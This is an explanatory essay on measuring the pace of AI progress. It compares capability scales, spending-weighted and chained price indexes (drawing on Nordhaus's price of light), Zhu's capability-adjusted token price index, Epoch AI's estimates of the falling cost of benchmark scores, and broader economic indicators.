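A sudden change of pace is relatively easy to date because its timing doesn't depend much on the scale. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a month until it reaches 10 and by 2 units a month after that. On a squared scale, the gain is 19 in the last month before the change and 44 in the first month after it, so the pace seems to rise 2.3-fold. Over a tenth of a month on each side, the gains are 1.99 and 4.04, a 2.03-fold rise. On any smooth scale, the ratio approaches 2 as the measurements get closer to the change. A scale could hide the change only if its own slope changed abruptly at that point.

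Averages, log-odds and factor models should all give the correct date for a sudden change if the list of tests stays the same and the scores are accurate and frequent. In practice, record-setting models come out months apart, so analysts have to compare periods of a year or more, and the shape of the scale then matters. Adding harder tests partway through can also abruptly change the scale.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its method looks for a single break point, while real accelerations may be more gradual. If the pace rose steadily from 10 points a year at the start of 2024 to 20 at the end of 2025, the method might put the break around the beginning of 2025, even though there was no sudden change then.

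A safer way to measure the pace of progress is to record when the best model first passes fixed marks on a fixed test, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. These dates stay the same whichever scale is used for the scores. They can show whether one company or country is catching up with another, but they can't prove that progress is accelerating, because the marks may not be equally far apart in difficulty.

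None of the rules measures speed by itself. Log-odds and factor models handle ceilings better than averages do, and they can combine tests of different difficulty, but their unit of progress still comes from the assumed curve. An average is easier to defend when each solved task has a known value, as it does for the customer who pays a fixed fee. Other tasks would need weights from outside the scores, such as how much people spend on the work.

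## Prices, spending and use as measures of progress

Economists who measure the cost of living also have to combine unlike things, since rent, bread and haircuts have no common unit. They weight each item by how much people spend on it. If a household spends $90 a week on food and $10 on lighting, a 10% fall in the price of food saves it $9 and the same fall in the price of lighting saves it $1, so the change in food prices counts nine times as much.

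In an unweighted average, splitting a benchmark in two doubles its influence. Weighting by spending fixes this. If a statistician lists candles and lamps separately, each is weighted by what people spend on it, so lighting as a whole counts for no more than before. But the statistician still has to decide what to list and when two products are the same item. If an AI subscription stays at $20 a month for three years while the model behind it becomes far more capable, the price of a subscription hasn't changed, but the price of a solved problem has fallen a long way.

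### The price of light

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, showed how much this decision can matter. An ordinary price index tracks the prices of things people buy to make light, such as candles and bulbs. Nordhaus instead priced the light itself in lumen-hours. In an hour, a one-lumen source gives one lumen-hour of light, and an old 60-watt bulb gives 860.

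*The Trouble with GDP* (2017) summarises two results for the price of light from 1800 to 1992. The price rose three- to fivefold by the ordinary method, but fell more than a hundredfold when measured per lumen-hour. Nordhaus estimated that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, which implies that the price actually fell about 300-fold.

An ordinary price index leaves out the improvement when one device replaces another. Suppose a candle and a new lamp both cost $1, but the lamp gives ten times as much light. The index tracks the candle's price until people stop buying candles, then tracks the lamp's price. If neither price changes, the index stays flat, even though the same amount of light now costs a tenth as much.

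Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's estimates that buying 1,000 lumen-hours of light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, or less than half a second, in 1992. By these estimates, the working time needed halved about every 22 years in the nineteenth century and every eight or nine years in the twentieth. The estimates reflect both cheaper light and rising wages, so better lighting may not explain all of the speed-up.

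A huge fall in one price may hardly move a spending-weighted index. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. With that weight, a 300-fold fall in the price of light lowers the general price level by only about 4%. If the share of spending itself were the measure of progress, lighting would appear not to have improved over those 300 years.

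### When spending moves to the cheaper task

Suppose people pay AI systems to translate documents and repair software. The cost of a translation halves, and the cost of a repair falls twentyfold. At first 90% of spending goes to translation and 10% to repairs, but later these shares are reversed.

With the first weights, work that used to cost $100 now costs $45 for the translations and $0.50 for the repairs, so the price index falls from 100 to 45.5, or about 2.2-fold. With the later weights, $10 of every $100 now goes to translations and $90 to repairs. At the old prices, the same work would have cost $20 and $1,800, so the index falls about 18-fold. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how much cheaper the old mix of work has become, while the second measures the price change for the new mix.

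Economists often compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two, which here is 6.3-fold. Another option is a chained index, which updates the weights at every step and multiplies the results. Suppose spending was evenly split halfway through the period, and each price fell by the same factor in both halves (1.41 for translations and 4.47 for repairs).

| Weights | Fall in the first half | Fall in the second half | Total fall |
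|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at the start of the period | 1.52-fold | 1.45-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Chained, using spending at the start of each half | 1.52-fold | 2.15-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Chained, using spending at the end of each half | 2.94-fold | 4.17-fold | 12.3-fold |
| Spending at the end of the period | 4.37-fold | 4.17-fold | 18.2-fold |

Chaining narrows the gap between the two indexes, but it also changes the trend. The price of each task fell at a constant rate, yet both chained indexes fall faster over time because spending moved towards the task whose price was falling faster. With fixed weights, the fall slows slightly.

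Updating the index more often would bring the two chained results closer together, at a fall of about 6.3-fold if spending shifted evenly. With the same starting and ending prices, a frequently updated index would fall almost 16-fold if all the spending moved at the very start, but about 2.5-fold if it moved only at the end.

### Tasks that nobody could buy before

A chained index can include a task only once the task has two prices. If no AI could do a task last year, one does it this year for $1,000, and another does it next year for $50, the index records the twentyfold fall in price but not that AI became able to do the task, which may matter more. A statistician could use a human expert's fee as the missing price. If the expert charged $5,000, the first AI cut the price to a fifth. This method fails for tasks that no human could do at any price, such as solving the Navier–Stokes problem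 in 2025.

Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2021) write in *Introduction to "Measuring and Accounting for Innovation in the Twenty-First Century"* that adjusting prices for new goods and changes in quality is as daunting as it was in the 1950s. AI adds a difficulty that Nordhaus didn't have when he measured the price of light, because intelligence has no unit comparable to the lumen-hour.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to get round this with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, much like Epoch AI's index. Zhu collected AI companies' list prices per token (a token is a word or part of one) and fitted the equation

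log *p* = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*ₜ

Here *p* is a model's price, *θ* is its capability, *β* is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability, and *δ*ₜ is the general price level in month *t* for a model of fixed capability. If *β* is 0.5 and a new model costs the same as an old one but is one unit more capable, this counts as a 39% price cut.

From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed each model's own price fell by only 7% a year. The gap has the same cause as with candles and lamps. A new model usually costs about as much as the models it surpasses, and companies rarely change a model's price after release. The average list price rose slightly, so the first index fell entirely because models became more capable.

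Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano joined the index. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, although the best models kept setting records on Epoch AI's index.

Zhu's estimate of how fast prices fall also depends on the spacing of the capability scale, so measuring progress by price still requires an interval scale. Six of the benchmarks linking older models to newer ones showed signs of contamination, meaning models may have trained on their questions. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but under one standard correction for measurement error it cut the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. In Zhu's main version, the fall went from 40% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance.

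The measured fall in prices also depends on how models are weighted. Among 56 models with usage records from 2025, prices at constant capability fell about 7-fold in a year with all models weighted equally, and about 22-fold with models weighted by the tokens people used. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but the larger fall under usage weighting makes sense if customers move to the models that offer the best value.

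The price of a finished task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. If the price per token halves but a new model uses four times as many tokens on each task, the task costs twice as much. Zhu couldn't establish whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, because the only token counts came from summer 2026.

### Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall

Epoch AI's estimate from September 2026 is closer to a price for finished work, since it measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that this cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The estimate uses the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

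*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) illustrates the method with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, the cheapest way to reach that score cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The price fell at least 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

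| What Epoch AI priced | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score level that AI has just reached | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later | 4.7-fold |

How fast the cost of reaching a score level falls depends more on the level's age than on the subject. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If half the levels in a sample were new and half were two years old, the average fall in cost would be about 19-fold a year. If only a fifth were new, it would be about 8-fold. A researcher who kept adding higher levels as models reached them could therefore find a faster fall than one who kept an old list, even if the cost at each level followed the same path.

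Estimates can also differ widely within a single subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. Its own study found that the price of a given score had fallen, but the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen because the newest models are expensive to run, so someone who always buys the best model may see no saving.

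The two 2026 estimates are hard to reconcile. Roodman's 13-fold annual fall is a 92% drop, compared with Zhu's 40%. Roodman follows the cheapest model and counts all the tokens needed for an answer, while Zhu covers the whole market and measures the price per token. But following the cheapest model can't fully explain the gap, because when Zhu did so above a fixed capability threshold, the price per token still fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. The periods and capability levels also differ, and newer models may need fewer tokens to reach the same score.

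Epoch AI's figure still depends on which tasks are included, since its benchmarks cover only tasks that a computer can mark. Extra training could bring a small, cheap model up to 75% on GPQA Diamond without making it as useful to a scientist as the expensive model that first reached that score. The estimate also doesn't weight benchmarks by spending, since hardly anyone pays for answers to exam questions. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira argued that the price of real work also includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly.

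### The least bad summary

Lewis, who argues that capability has no natural scale, thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress. The price people will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, whereas a score of 300 on Epoch AI's index would mean little to most people. Lewis adds that in most accounts of AI transforming the world, AI has drastic economic effects along the way. If these effects don't appear, the transformation may not have happened.

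The argument is persuasive for questions about the economy. It also gives a reason to prefer suites of paid work such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because researchers could weight the tasks by what people are paid to do them. But Lewis doesn't claim that money measures capability, and the economic measures disagree with one another as much as the benchmarks do.

| Measure | Recent change |
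|---|---|
| Cost of a given benchmark score | Falls 13-fold a year |
| List price per token at constant capability | Falls 40% a year |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | Grows 4-fold a year |
| The world's capacity to run AI agents | Grew 4.6-fold in a year |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet |

The figures for spending and capacity come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which also reports that the chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while their basic computing power grew only 2.6-fold. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. These numbers measure different things, though any of them could support a headline about how fast AI is progressing.

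Revenue can even fall as AI improves, because it is price multiplied by the amount sold. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and customers buy ten times as many tasks, revenue falls by 23%. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very quickly, which suggests that demand has grown faster than prices have fallen.

Prices may also be misleading if AI companies sell below cost. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may come from growing subsidies. But subsidies probably can't explain most of it. If costs had stayed the same, a company that initially charged its full costs would be charging 8% of them after one 13-fold price drop and 0.6% after two.

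Delay is a bigger problem for working out when the pace of progress changed. Lewis suggests that earlier models may have been good enough to transform programming before tools and working habits caught up. Suppose important abilities arrive in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and businesses take four, three and two years to adopt them. The economic effects then appear one year apart, in 2026, 2027 and 2028, even though the abilities arrived two years apart. Faster adoption therefore looks like faster progress in AI.

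Uneven adoption can also hide progress. If AI doubled output per hour in an industry that makes up 2% of the economy, national output would rise by only about 2%, which would be hard to tell from ordinary growth if it took several years. Even within software, METR's studies of programmers, which Lewis cites, found effects ranging from about 20% slower work to 20% faster work, with many caveats, while the time horizon grew from about one hour to five.

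Some of the value AI creates is never bought or sold. Corrado and colleagues note that GDP leaves out most of what households produce for themselves and many benefits of free digital services. If someone who used to pay an accountant $300 gets an equally good tax return from a free chatbot, measured spending on tax advice falls by $300. A spending-weighted index would also give no weight to the mathematical papers that OpenAI published in October, because they were free to read. Such an index is reasonable for measuring household budgets, but it is a poor measure of what AI can do.
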